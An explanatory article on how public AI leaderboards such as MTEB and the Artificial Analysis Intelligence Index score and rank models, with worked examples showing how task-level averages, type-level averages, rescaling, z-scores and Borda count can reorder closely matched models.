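# How public leaderboards such as MTEB rank AI models, and how reporting conventions can distort comparisons between them

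## What model leaderboards are and how MTEB works

A model leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their results on a common test. Each row shows one model's scores, usually with a few facts about the model, such as its size.

Engineers use leaderboards to shortlist models for a product, and developers cite their models' rankings when they release them. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) presents a family of search models as state of the art on three public tests, as of the 30 November 2026 leaderboards. Researchers also copy scores from leaderboards to compare with their own. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) compares a new Google model with the top-ranked small models on each benchmark, and takes nearly all of those models' scores from public leaderboards without rerunning the tests.

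### Scores on fixed tasks and votes between answers

On a score-based leaderboard, every model is run on the same tests, and a program scores the output against known answers. Examples include MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark; HELM, a broad test of language models from Stanford University; and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the model-hosting company Hugging Face ran from 2023 to 2025. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial and open models itself, publishes an index of the same kind. The results form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each task, which then has to be reduced to a single ranking.

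Chatbot Arena, now Arena, collects votes instead. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one. The votes form a long list of contests between pairs of models, with no answer key or grid of scores. The operator ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry rating to each one, a number chosen so that the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

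Anyone with the hardware can rerun a fixed task, check the score, and see which tasks a model did badly on. But most of the test data are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. Votes come from new prompts, which are harder to train on in advance, but they record what visitors liked, and nobody can rerun them to check the result. Fixed tests can also require a lot of computing. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that running HELM on one language model with 7 billion parameters takes more than 4,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). MTEB's project page also lists an MTEB Arena, but people use "the MTEB leaderboard" to mean the table of scores.

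### What an embedding model does

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector, or embedding), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Suppose a search engine has three documents: "Repairing a punctured inner tube", "Bicycle sales fell last year" and "A recipe for flat bread". A user asks, "How do I fix a flat bicycle tyre?" Only the first document is useful, but it shares no keywords with the question, while the other two match on "bicycle" and "flat".

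Suppose a toy embedding model gives each text two numbers. The question becomes (0.8, 0.6), the repair guide (0.6, 0.8), the sales report (1, 0) and the recipe (−0.6, 0.8). The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for a question *q* and a document *d* is

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|).

All four vectors have length 1, so the engine can score each document by multiplying its numbers by the corresponding numbers in the query and adding the results. The repair guide gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, the sales report 0.80 and the recipe 0. The engine returns the documents in that order, with the correct one first.

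Real vectors are longer (EmbeddingGemma 2 produces 768 numbers per text), but the procedure is the same. Each search takes little compute because the engine embeds its documents once, in advance, and then only has to embed the question and do the multiplications. Chatbots that look up documents before they answer often rely on this procedure.

Large language models can do many of the same jobs as embedding models, but at a much higher price. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (Lee, 2026) compared ten language models with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks. The best language model averaged 77.6 and the best embedding model 77.2. A language model cost up to 1,431 times as much as an embedding model of comparable quality, about $154 against $0.11 to run the tests once. The language models did better on searches that require reasoning, and the embedding models did better on classification.

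### Tasks, task types and metrics

In MTEB, a task is one dataset together with the procedure and metric for scoring a model on it. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) grouped tasks into eight types. For every type, the model only produces vectors, and a fixed program uses them to perform the task and compute the score. The last two columns below give the number of tasks of each type in the paper's English results and in MTEB(Multilingual), the benchmark that Enevoldsen and colleagues published in 2025.

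| Task type | What the program does with the vectors | Main metric | English, 2022 | Multilingual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | It ranks a whole collection of documents by similarity to each query. | nDCG@10 | 15 | 18 |
| Reranking | It reorders a given list of relevant and irrelevant texts for each query. | Mean average precision | 4 | 6 |
| Classification | It trains a simple classifier on the vectors of labelled texts, then labels new ones. | Accuracy | 12 | 43 |
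| Clustering | It sorts the vectors into as many groups as the dataset has labels. | V-measure | 11 | 17 |
| Pair classification | It decides from their similarity whether two texts are, say, duplicates. | Average precision | 3 | 11 |
| Semantic textual similarity | It compares the similarity of two sentences with a human rating. | Spearman correlation | 10 | 16 |
| Bitext mining | It looks for each sentence's translation among sentences in another language. | F1 | 0 | 13 |
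| Summarization | It scores machine summaries by their similarity to human-written ones. | Spearman correlation | 1 | 0 |

The multilingual benchmark also has five multilabel classification tasks, where a text can have several labels, and a few instruction retrieval tasks, where the query comes with written directions about what to look for.

The retrieval metric, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), covers only the first ten results and gives more credit to relevant documents that rank higher. If a query has only one relevant document and the engine ranks it at position *r* in the top ten, the score is 1/log₂(*r* + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. The score is 0 if the document ranks lower than tenth. If the toy search engine had ranked the sales report above the repair guide, its score would have dropped from 1 to 0.63.

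Accuracy is the share of texts that get the right label. V-measure is high when each cluster holds texts of a single label and all the texts of a label land in the same cluster; cluster names do not matter. Spearman correlation compares two orderings, and it reaches 1 when the model's similarities put the sentence pairs in exactly the same order as the human ratings, even if the numbers differ. Average precision, like nDCG, is higher when the right items appear early, and F1 accounts for both wrong matches and missed ones.

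Leaderboards show all of these as numbers out of 100, which makes them look more alike than they are. In the multilingual results of Enevoldsen and colleagues, multilingual-e5-large-instruct had the highest score of twelve models on semantic similarity (76.8), clustering (51.5) and multilabel classification (22.9). Because these scores come from different metrics, they don't show that the model was three times as good at similarity as at multilabel classification. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) identifies this mixture of metrics as the reason rankings depend so heavily on the aggregation rule, which turns many scores into one.

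### From 58 datasets to more than 500 tasks

Before MTEB, developers often tested embedding models on little besides semantic similarity, and the results did not carry over to other uses. In MTEB's 2022 results, SimCSE-BERT-sup and MiniLM-L6 have almost the same similarity score (79.12 and 78.90), but SimCSE-BERT-sup scores 21.82 on retrieval, about half of MiniLM-L6's 41.95. Someone who chose a search model by its similarity score could have picked the one that was much worse at retrieval.

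The first version of MTEB had 58 datasets in 112 languages, though only ten of the datasets were multilingual. Muennighoff and colleagues ran 33 models on it and found that none led on all seven English task types. In its October 2022 launch post, *MTEB*, Hugging Face invited others to submit models and datasets. The leaderboard later covered more than 300 models.

The 2025 expansion, MMTEB, brought the collection to over 500 tasks of ten types in more than 250 languages, or more than 1,000 counting those that appear only in bitext mining. Contributors from universities and companies, many of them native speakers of the languages concerned, supplied the datasets and had to run two multilingual models on every new task. A main contributor reviewed each dataset. Reviewers looked again at a task if a model scored close to chance or close to perfect, or if the two models scored about the same,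 since any of these results can indicate a bug or poor data.

Many small research groups would have lacked the computing power to run so many tests. The original English MTEB already took up to two days on one GPU for a moderately large model. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore shrank the datasets. For retrieval, they kept at most 1,000 queries and used several existing search models to pick the 250 most promising documents for each, keeping only those. This cut the largest collections from over 5 million documents to at most 250,000. Running a 7-billion-parameter model on their new English benchmark takes about three hours, though on a newer GPU.

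### Removing the predictable tasks

A rank on the leaderboard applies to one benchmark, which is a named, fixed list of tasks. The two most important benchmarks for text are MTEB(Multilingual) and MTEB(eng, v2), which covers English. Enevoldsen and colleagues built both by removing tasks whose results they could predict from the other tasks.

For MTEB(Multilingual) they started with 550 tasks and dropped machine-translated datasets, datasets with unclear licences and highly specialised ones such as code search. That left 343. They then ran a set of representative models on all of these and repeated the following steps:

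1. Hide one task, set one model aside, and fit a linear regression that predicts scores on the hidden task from the other models' scores on the remaining tasks.
2. Use the regression to guess the score of the model set aside.
3. Do this for every model and every task, and compare the guesses with the real scores by Spearman correlation.
4. Delete the task with the highest correlation and begin again.

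The team stopped removing tasks when even the most predictable one had a correlation below 0.8 between its predicted and actual scores. They kept a task if removing it would have eliminated a language from its task type, or if the predictions ranked models well but were too far from the actual scores. Speakers of the languages then reviewed the list where possible, and the team manually replaced some tasks with better ones. This left 132 tasks.

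The team reduced the English list from 56 tasks to 41 by the same method, with a stricter cut-off of 0.9. These totals come from the paper's summary table; parts of its text give 131 and 40. The team also left out datasets that developers often use for training, such as MS MARCO and Natural Questions. The tested models' rankings on the old and new English lists had a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The small English models did worse on the new list, probably because they had trained on the removed datasets.

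This pruning makes sense because a plain average over tasks counts near-duplicates twice. For example, FEVER and ClimateFEVER, two retrieval tasks in the 2022 benchmark, draw on the same documents. But whether a task's scores are predictable depends on the models as well as the task. The dozen models in the MMTEB results date from 2024 or earlier, and a task that added nothing to a comparison among them might still distinguish between models from late 2026.

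### Benchmark versions and software versions

MTEB(eng, v2) is a list of 41 English tasks, while MTEB v2 is a release of the Python package that runs the tests. Hugging Face's *Introducing MTEB v2* (2025) announced the release on 20 October 2025. It brought a simpler command for running an evaluation, support for images alongside text, and one data format for retrieval and reranking, but it did not define a new English list. The package has developed quickly since then, and *mteb 2.27.22* (Enevoldsen, Tazi and Reimers, 2026) is dated 23 November 2026.

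Someone comparing two models needs to check the benchmark version first. Scores on MTEB(eng, v1) and MTEB(eng, v2) are averages over different tasks, so they are not comparable, whichever software produced them. MTEB's *Available Benchmarks* lists the tasks in each benchmark, with their type and language. The software version matters for reproducing a score exactly. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes the engineering behind this reproducibility, including the dataset quality checks that let the project grow without breaking what already worked.

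### Reading one row

In mid-2025 the software developer Willison posted a picture of the leaderboard with columns for rank, model, zero-shot, memory usage, number of parameters, embedding dimensions and maximum tokens. The scores come after these. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, serves as an example. Its figures here are those Schechter Vera and colleagues reported in October 2026 for MTEB(Multilingual, v2), the current version of the multilingual list.

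**Rank** is the model's place by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a model one point for each model it beats on each task. A model can therefore rank above another that has a higher average score.

**Zero-shot** is MTEB's figure for the share of the benchmark's datasets that a model did not train on.

**Number of parameters** is the count of adjustable values inside the model, here 596 million. **Memory usage** depends on that count and on how the values are stored. At two bytes per parameter, this model needs about 1.2 gigabytes, but the compressed copy that Willison installed takes up 639 megabytes.

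**Embedding dimensions** is the length of the vector, here 1,024 numbers. Longer vectors make the search index larger. At four bytes per number, a million documents need about 4.1 gigabytes with this model and 3.1 with a 768-number model such as EmbeddingGemma 2.

**Maximum tokens** is the length of the longest text the model can take in, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. MTEB does not limit the length of its texts, so a model with a low maximum has to cut off the end of long documents.

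**Mean (Task)**, 64.34 for this model, is the plain average over all tasks. **Mean (TaskType)**, 56.01, is the average of the per-type averages, so every task type counts equally. A column for each task type follows.

Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard* describes a rebuilt version of the site that lets readers filter by domain, language and task, and pin models side by side.

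MTEB has no single leader because each benchmark has its own table. RTEB, a separate set of retrieval tasks, went live in a new Retrieval section of the site in October 2025 (InfoQ, 2025). According to Oldridge, who presented the models, Nvidia's Nemotron family was the state of the art there on 30 November 2026. That standing applies only to retrieval, not to the multilingual table. On MTEB(Multilingual, v2), jina-embeddings-v5-omni-nano had the highest Mean (Task) in October 2026, 65.52, among the models with under a billion parameters in the main comparison by Schechter Vera and colleagues.

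## Averaging scores over tasks and task types

MTEB gives every model two averages, Mean (Task) and Mean (TaskType), and they can put the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks in *K* types, with *n*ₖ tasks in type *k*, and a model scores *s*ₜ on task *t*. Then:

Mean (Task) = (1/*N*) × the sum of *s*ₜ over all tasks

Mean (TaskType) = (1/*K*) × the sum of *m*ₖ over all types, where *m*ₖ is the model's average score on the *n*ₖ tasks of type *k*

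Mean (Task) and Mean (TaskType) are both weighted averages of the same task scores. Mean (Task) gives each of the *N* tasks a weight of 1/*N*, so a type with more tasks counts for more. Mean (TaskType) gives each of the *K* types a weight of 1/*K*, split equally among its tasks, so each task in a type with *n*ₖ tasks has a weight of 1/(*K* × *n*ₖ).

The choice between averaging over tasks and averaging over task types matters most for types with few tasks. MTEB(eng, v2) has 41 tasks in seven types, but only one summarization task. That task has a weight of 1/41 (2.4%) in Mean (Task) and 1/7 (14.3%) in Mean (TaskType), where it counts as much as all ten retrieval tasks together.

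The same choice comes up on leaderboards with only one kind of task. *HAKARI-Bench*, which ranks search models on hundreds of small retrieval tasks, offers a Micro Mean and a Macro Mean of the same scores. In general usage, a micro mean averages all the items directly, and a macro mean averages the group averages.

### Working out both averages

*LGAI-Embedding-Preview Technical Report* (Choi, Kim et al., 2025) compares an embedding model from LG AI Research with ten others on MTEB(eng, v2), using leaderboard results from 7 June 2025. It gives each model's score for every task type, which is enough to calculate both averages. The table below does this for ByteDance's Seed1.5-Embedding and Google's gemini-embedding-001. The last two columns show how much each task type adds to or subtracts from Seed1.5's lead.

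| Task type | Tasks | Weight in Mean (Task) | Seed1.5 | Gemini | Effect on Mean (Task) lead | Effect on Mean (TaskType) lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 10 | 24.4% | 67.45 | 64.35 | +0.76 | +0.44 |
| Semantic similarity | 9 | 22.0% | 87.23 | 85.29 | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| Clustering | 8 | 19.5% | 60.83 | 59.39 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| Classification | 8 | 19.5% | 89.88 | 90.05 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
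| Pair classification | 3 | 7.3% | 87.39 | 87.70 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Reranking | 2 | 4.9% | 50.67 | 48.59 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Summarization | 1 | 2.4% | 36.44 | 38.28 | −0.04 | −0.26 |
| **Total** | 41 | 100% | | | **+1.46** | **+0.89** |

(The effects do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Mean (Task) is the average of the seven task-type scores, weighted by the number of tasks in each type (41 in total). This gives 74.76 for Seed1.5 and 73.30 for Gemini, the same as the published figures. Mean (TaskType) is the unweighted average of the seven scores, which is 68.56 for Seed1.5 and 67.66 for Gemini.

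Seed1.5 leads Gemini on both averages, but its lead is more than a third smaller in Mean (TaskType) than in Mean (Task). About half of its lead in Mean (Task) comes from retrieval, which has less weight in Mean (TaskType) because every task type counts equally. Gemini's advantage in summarization barely affects the lead in Mean (Task), but reduces it by a quarter of a point in Mean (TaskType).

Both models' Mean (TaskType) is also about six points lower than their Mean (Task). Summarization and reranking scores are low for every model in the comparison, and Mean (TaskType) gives these types more weight, so the gap does not reflect the two models' quality. A Mean (Task) from one paper is therefore not comparable with a Mean (TaskType) from another, even if both papers call the figure "the MTEB average".

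### When the order changes

The two averages can rank a pair of models differently if one model is better on the task types with many tasks and the other is better on the types with few. This happens in Enevoldsen and colleagues' results for MTEB(Indic), a benchmark of 23 tasks in languages of India and its neighbours. GritLM-7B scores higher than e5-mistral-7b-instruct when scores are averaged over tasks (60.2 to 60.0), but lower when they are averaged over task types (58.0 to 58.4).

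Thirteen of the 23 tasks are classification, so classification gets 57% of the weight in Mean (Task) and 14% in Mean (TaskType). GritLM-7B scores slightly higher on classification, 60.0 to 59.6, which adds 0.23 points to its lead in Mean (Task) but only 0.06 in Mean (TaskType).

Pair classification, clustering, semantic similarity and reranking have one task each. E5-mistral-7b-instruct scores 5.2 points higher than GritLM-7B on pair classification and 4.7 points higher on clustering. Together, these two datasets shift the comparison in its favour by 0.43 points when scores are averaged over tasks, but by 1.41 points when they are averaged over types. GritLM-7B's 4.2-point lead on the similarity dataset offsets some of this, but not enough to prevent the reversal. The reversal therefore depends on a few individual datasets, and might not have occurred with a different clustering dataset.

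Closely matched models are the most likely to change places. In the English comparison by Choi and colleagues, the top five models and the last-placed one keep their positions whichever average one uses. The other five have a Mean (Task) between 69.31 and 69.81, and four of them change position:

| Position | By Mean (Task) | By Mean (TaskType) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | NV-Embed-v2 (69.81) | Linq-Embed-Mistral (65.29) |
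| 7 | Linq-Embed-Mistral (69.80) | NV-Embed-v2 (65.00) |
| 8 | text-embedding-005 (69.60) | SFR-Embedding-Mistral (64.94) |
| 9 | text-embedding-004 (69.53) | text-embedding-004 (64.81) |
| 10 | SFR-Embedding-Mistral (69.31) | text-embedding-005 (64.77) |

Google's text-embedding-005 has a higher average over tasks than its predecessor, text-embedding-004, but a lower average over task types. The difference comes from the single summarization dataset, on which the older model scores 1.07 points higher. Without that dataset, the newer model would lead on both averages.

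### What goes wrong when metrics differ

Even when all task types have equal weight, those on which models' scores vary more have more influence on the ranking. If all the models score about the same on a type, that type adds nearly the same amount to every average and hardly affects the order. Among the eleven models in the English comparison, clustering scores range from 47.66 to 60.83, while reranking scores range from 48.48 to 50.67. Both types have a weight of 1/7 in Mean (TaskType), so clustering can contribute up to 1.88 points to the difference between two of these models' means, and reranking up to 0.31.

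A narrow range of scores may mean that the models are about equally good, or it may come from the metric or the datasets. The average gives a one-point difference the same weight in either case.

Chance levels also differ between tasks. A model that guesses between "toxic" and "not toxic" is right about half the time if the two labels are equally common. A model that guesses among six emotions is right about a sixth of the time. An accuracy of 55% is close to useless in the first case but respectable in the second. Chance scores are near zero for retrieval from a large collection and for semantic similarity. Similarity scores can be negative because they are correlations. The English model all-mpnet-base, for example, scores −2.5 on the one similarity task in MTEB(Indic).

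The instruction retrieval tasks in MTEB(Multilingual) are scored with an unusual metric, p-MRR, which measures how a model's ranking of documents responds to a change in the written instructions. A model that ignores the instructions scores zero. Enevoldsen and colleagues include these tasks in the average over tasks but leave them out of the average over types, because few models supported them.

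The top model in that paper, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, averages 64.7 on the 129 tasks outside instruction retrieval. Its published average over all 132 tasks is 63.2, so it must have scored close to zero on the three instruction retrieval tasks. Including instruction retrieval as a ninth type with a score of zero would have lowered its average over types from 62.1 to 55.2, about 8 points below its average over tasks. The two averages of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on the current version of the benchmark, 64.34 and 56.01, differ by a similar amount, which suggests that the live leaderboard does include the ninth type.

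Some composite scores mix metrics that reward opposite behaviour. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as agents that answer financial questions by calling data tools. The overall score averages nine metrics. A program calculates three of them on a scale from 0 to 1, and a language model rates the other six from 1 to 5. Dividing the ratings by five before averaging reproduces the published totals, so even the worst rating earns 0.2.

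Subtracting one from each rating and dividing the result by four would remove that floor. The weakest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, would drop from 0.412 to 0.290, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.788 to 0.740. The order of the 13 models would stay the same.

A more serious problem is that Qwen-3.5-9B gets a perfect 1.000 on two efficiency metrics, which measure whether a model avoids unnecessary steps and duplicate calls. These metrics make up more than half of its total score. According to Cao and colleagues, weak models look efficient because they call very few tools, or the wrong ones. No rescaling would fix this problem. A better design would count efficiency only when the answer is correct.

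### Rescaling, z-scores and medians

The usual correction for chance is to rescale each score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard averaged raw scores. Hugging Face relaunched it with harder tests in June 2024 and began rescaling the scores before averaging them. The new tests included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question. Guessing gives a score of about 25% on GPQA and 10% on MMLU-Pro.

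Suppose model A scores 45 on GPQA and 50 on MMLU-Pro, while model B scores 35 and 61. B has the higher raw average, 48.0 to 47.5. After rescaling, A has 26.7 and 44.4, and B has 13.3 and 56.7, so A has the higher average, 35.6 to 35.0. Rescaling makes a raw point on GPQA worth 1.33 and a raw point on MMLU-Pro worth 1.11, so it is another way of changing the weights, though one with a clear justification.

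MTEB averages raw scores. Rescaling them so that random guessing scores zero would help with its classification tasks, where the number of labels varies, but it would do little for retrieval or semantic similarity, where random guessing already scores near zero. Clustering scores would also still span a much wider range than reranking scores.

Z-scores deal with the range directly by giving every task or type the same spread. A model's z-score is its score minus the average score of all the models, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from that average. In the English comparison, averaging the z-scores for the seven types with equal weights puts LGAI-Embedding-Preview first with 1.02, ahead of Seed1.5 with 0.95, although Seed1.5 leads on both of MTEB's means.

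The main drawback is that a model's z-score depends on which other models are in the table. One of the eleven, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, does much worse than the rest on pair classification. Without it, the standard deviation for that type would drop from 0.78 to 0.47, and each point of difference on pair classification would count for about two-thirds more. Z-scores also magnify tiny differences, which may be noise, on tasks where all the models do about equally well.

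A median ignores extreme values, which makes it useful for summarizing many numbers of the same kind. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, models' scores fell by two points on average, but the median drop was only 0.6 points. The typical model's score barely changed, and a few must have dropped a lot.

Taking the median of one model's scores across different metrics works badly. The median of seven task-type scores is the fourth highest, and for nine of the eleven English models that is the retrieval score, because nDCG scores tend to fall between the high accuracy scores and the low summarization scores. A median would therefore rank these nine models by retrieval alone. Rules that use only the order of the models on each task avoid the problem of differing scales, but they discard the size of the differences between models.

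### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The weights in embedding leaderboards mostly follow from the number of datasets in each task type. The operator of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which ranks language models, chooses the index's weights openly and often revises them. Version 5, released on 27 October 2026, has four categories worth 25% each and nine tests with unequal weights. The last column gives the leader on each test at launch.

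| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects with many source files | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1812 Elo) |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source projects | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
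| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks on a command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows on a command line | 15% | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions, with credit for not guessing | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (48 net) |
| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult expert questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |

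Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Opus 5.5 led on only three of the nine tests, and five other models led on the remaining six.

Most of the tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis fits mainly to comparisons between pairs of submissions. To combine it with the percentages, the firm subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 0.656, which contributes 9.8 points to the model's total at the test's official weight of 15%. A difference of 100 Elo points is worth 0.75 index points, but it would be worth twice as much at the same official weight if the firm divided by 1,000.

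The firm also freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language models, points out that the published rating can change afterwards, so the four category scores may no longer average exactly to the official total. They still do in his example, Mistral Large 4, which has category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 and a total of 26.0.

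AA-Omniscience contributes two numbers to the index: the share of correct answers, weighted at 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate, weighted at 5%. A model that declined every question would get nothing for the first and the full five points for the second. FinTrace's efficiency metrics can also reward a model for doing nothing, but here the reward is limited to 5% of the index.

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index gave 30% of the total weight to two new tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, at 15% each. To make room, Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA (10%), SciCode (10%) and AA-LCR (5%), and cut GDP.pdf from 10% to 5%. It also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with the refined HLE-Diamond, and switched to new versions of CritPt and AA-Omniscience. Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder to train on, now make up 60% of the index.

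These changes greatly affected the comparison between open and closed models. Artificial Analysis reports that the best open-weights model, one whose developer lets others download it, was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. (The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet been released for download.) It scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, and this difference accounts for 3.75 of the 12 points. On FrontierCode 2.0, no open model scored above 28%, while Opus 5.5 scored 46%, which accounts for at least another 2.7 points. More than half of the new gap therefore comes from two tests that were not in the index before. The older version may have understated the gap, but a reader who saw only the two totals might think that open models had suddenly got worse.

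Removing easy questions also changes a test's effective weight. The second version of CritPt has 70 problems, like the first, but the index counts only 40 of them. The other 30 are problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the hard subset, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models solved all the easy problems, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%, and the gap would shrink from 11 points to about 6. For models at this level, dropping the easy problems has the same effect on the gap in the index as raising the test's weight from 10% to 17.5%.

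A test on which every leading model does equally well has almost no influence on their order, and Artificial Analysis eventually removes such tests from its index. It dropped GPQA Diamond in version 4.2, on 4 September, because models had saturated it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The index's category weights were equal in January, changed in June to 34% for agent tasks and 18% for general ones, and became equal again in October. An index score therefore needs a version number, as an MTEB score does.

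### Which average to use, and when to use neither

Mean (Task) is the safer choice when some types have very few tasks. Each dataset counts for 1/*N* of the score, so one faulty or unusual dataset has a limited effect. However, types with more datasets get more weight, and the number of datasets often reflects what was easy to collect. Classification makes up 43 of the 132 tasks in MTEB(Multilingual), but nobody has shown that it accounts for a third of embedding use.

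Mean (TaskType) gives each task type equal weight, however many tasks it contains, so it suits someone who wants an all-round model and considers the types equally important. It works best when every type has several tasks. MTEB(eng, v2) has only one summarization dataset, so a seventh of the average depends on that dataset's quirks. Someone who publishes a comparison can avoid most of these problems by reporting both Mean (Task) and Mean (TaskType), along with the score and number of tasks for each type, so that readers can apply their own weights.

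Most people who choose an embedding model have a particular use in mind, and for them the column for one task type is usually more informative than either mean. In the English comparison, jasper_en_vision_language_v1 is fourth of eleven on both averages but has the lowest retrieval score, 56.05. NV-Embed-v2 is sixth on one average and seventh on the other, and scores 62.84 on retrieval. Someone who used either average to choose between these two for a search engine would pick the wrong one. When Muennighoff and colleagues launched MTEB in 2022, they recommended looking at the leaderboard's separate tabs before choosing a model.

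The column for a single task type also avoids most of the trouble with mixed metrics, since its tasks generally use the same metric. But it is still an average, over ten datasets for English retrieval, and because it covers fewer tasks than the overall average, it depends more on which ones the benchmark includes. Searching legal documents may have little in common with the tasks in most of those ten datasets.

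If an application involves more than one task type, its developer can set weights to match, such as 80% retrieval and 20% classification. With those weights, NV-Embed-v2 scores 67.7 and jasper_en_vision_language_v1 scores 62.9. The developer should fix the weights before looking at the scores, because when models are closely matched, some set of weights will often put a favourite first.

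## Turning scores into ranks

MTEB orders its leaderboard by Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda published in 1781. The rule uses only the order of the models on each task, so it can combine metrics such as accuracy and correlation without converting them to a common scale. But it ignores how far apart the models' scores are, and it makes a model's place depend on which other models are in the table.

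### Borda count, step by step

For a benchmark with *M* models, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Sort the models by their score on one task.
2. Give each model one point for every model below it, so that first place earns *M* − 1 points and last place earns none.
3. Where two models tie, give each of them half a point for the other.
4. Do the same for every task, add up each model's points, and rank the models by their totals.

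Enevoldsen and colleagues handle ties with the "tournament Borda count", a term that usually means the half-point rule in step 3. If four models score 81.0, 74.2, 74.2 and 30.5 on a task, they get 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0 points. The leader would still get 3 points with a score of 74.3, and the last model would still get 0 with 74.1.

Every task contributes the same number of points, whatever its metric. This corrects for mismatched scales, but not for the uneven number of tasks per type. On MTEB(Multilingual), classification tasks contribute a third of the points, the same as their weight in Mean (Task).

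### A higher rank with a lower average

Enevoldsen and colleagues ranked twelve models on MTEB(Multilingual). In the middle of their table, Borda count and Mean (Task) disagree:

| Model | Borda rank | Points | Average place on a task | Mean (Task) | Rank by Mean (Task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-base | 5 | 944 | 5.8 | 57.0 | 5 |
| multilingual-mpnet-base | 6 | 830 | 6.7 | 52.0 | 8 |
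| multilingual-e5-small | 7 | 784 | 7.1 | 55.5 | 6 |
| LaBSE | 8 | 719 | 7.6 | 52.1 | 7 |
| multilingual-MiniLM-L12 | 9 | 603 | 8.4 | 48.8 | 9 |

The published points fit a version of the rule that awards 12 points for first place and 1 for last. Under this version, the total over 132 tasks would be 10,296 points, and the twelve published totals add up to 10,289. The extra point per task doesn't change the ranks. A model's average place is 13 minus its points per task, which gives the fourth column.

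Multilingual-e5-small's mean score is 3.5 points higher than multilingual-mpnet-base's. It trails by 4.9 points on pair classification, but it is slightly ahead on clustering and multilabel classification and leads by an average of 6.9 points on the other five task types. Borda count ignores the size of these leads, so multilingual-mpnet-base ranks higher because it finishes about a third of a place higher on the average task. The same reversal occurs on MTEB(Europe), where multilingual-mpnet-base has more Borda points (463 to 399) but a lower mean score (54.4 to 55.0).

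The comparison with LaBSE is better evidence for Borda count because it shows a difference that the mean hides. LaBSE's mean score is only 0.1 points higher than multilingual-mpnet-base's, but LaBSE ranks almost a full place lower on average across tasks.

Disagreements of this kind also occur at the top. Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B*, introduced an Nvidia model that ranked first on MTEB(Multilingual, v2) on 21 October 2025. The table lists that day's top four in order of Mean (Task):

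| Model | Mean (Task) | Mean (TaskType) | Borda votes | Borda rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.58 | 61.69 | 39,364 | 3 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 69.46 | 61.09 | 39,573 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 69.45 | 60.86 | 39,099 | 4 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 68.37 | 59.59 | 39,368 | 2 |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B led on both means and came third. Gemini came second with the lowest means of the four.

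Babakhin and colleagues defend the ranking by arguing that a few very high scores can inflate a mean, while Borda count rewards a model that does well across all 131 tasks. They had an interest in the answer, since their own model won by this rule and would have come second by either mean. Their results by task type offer little support for the argument. Qwen3-Embedding-8B beats the Nvidia model on five of the nine types: classification, clustering, pair classification, retrieval and semantic similarity. Its lead in mean score therefore does not come from a single type, though a few datasets within those types could still account for much of it.

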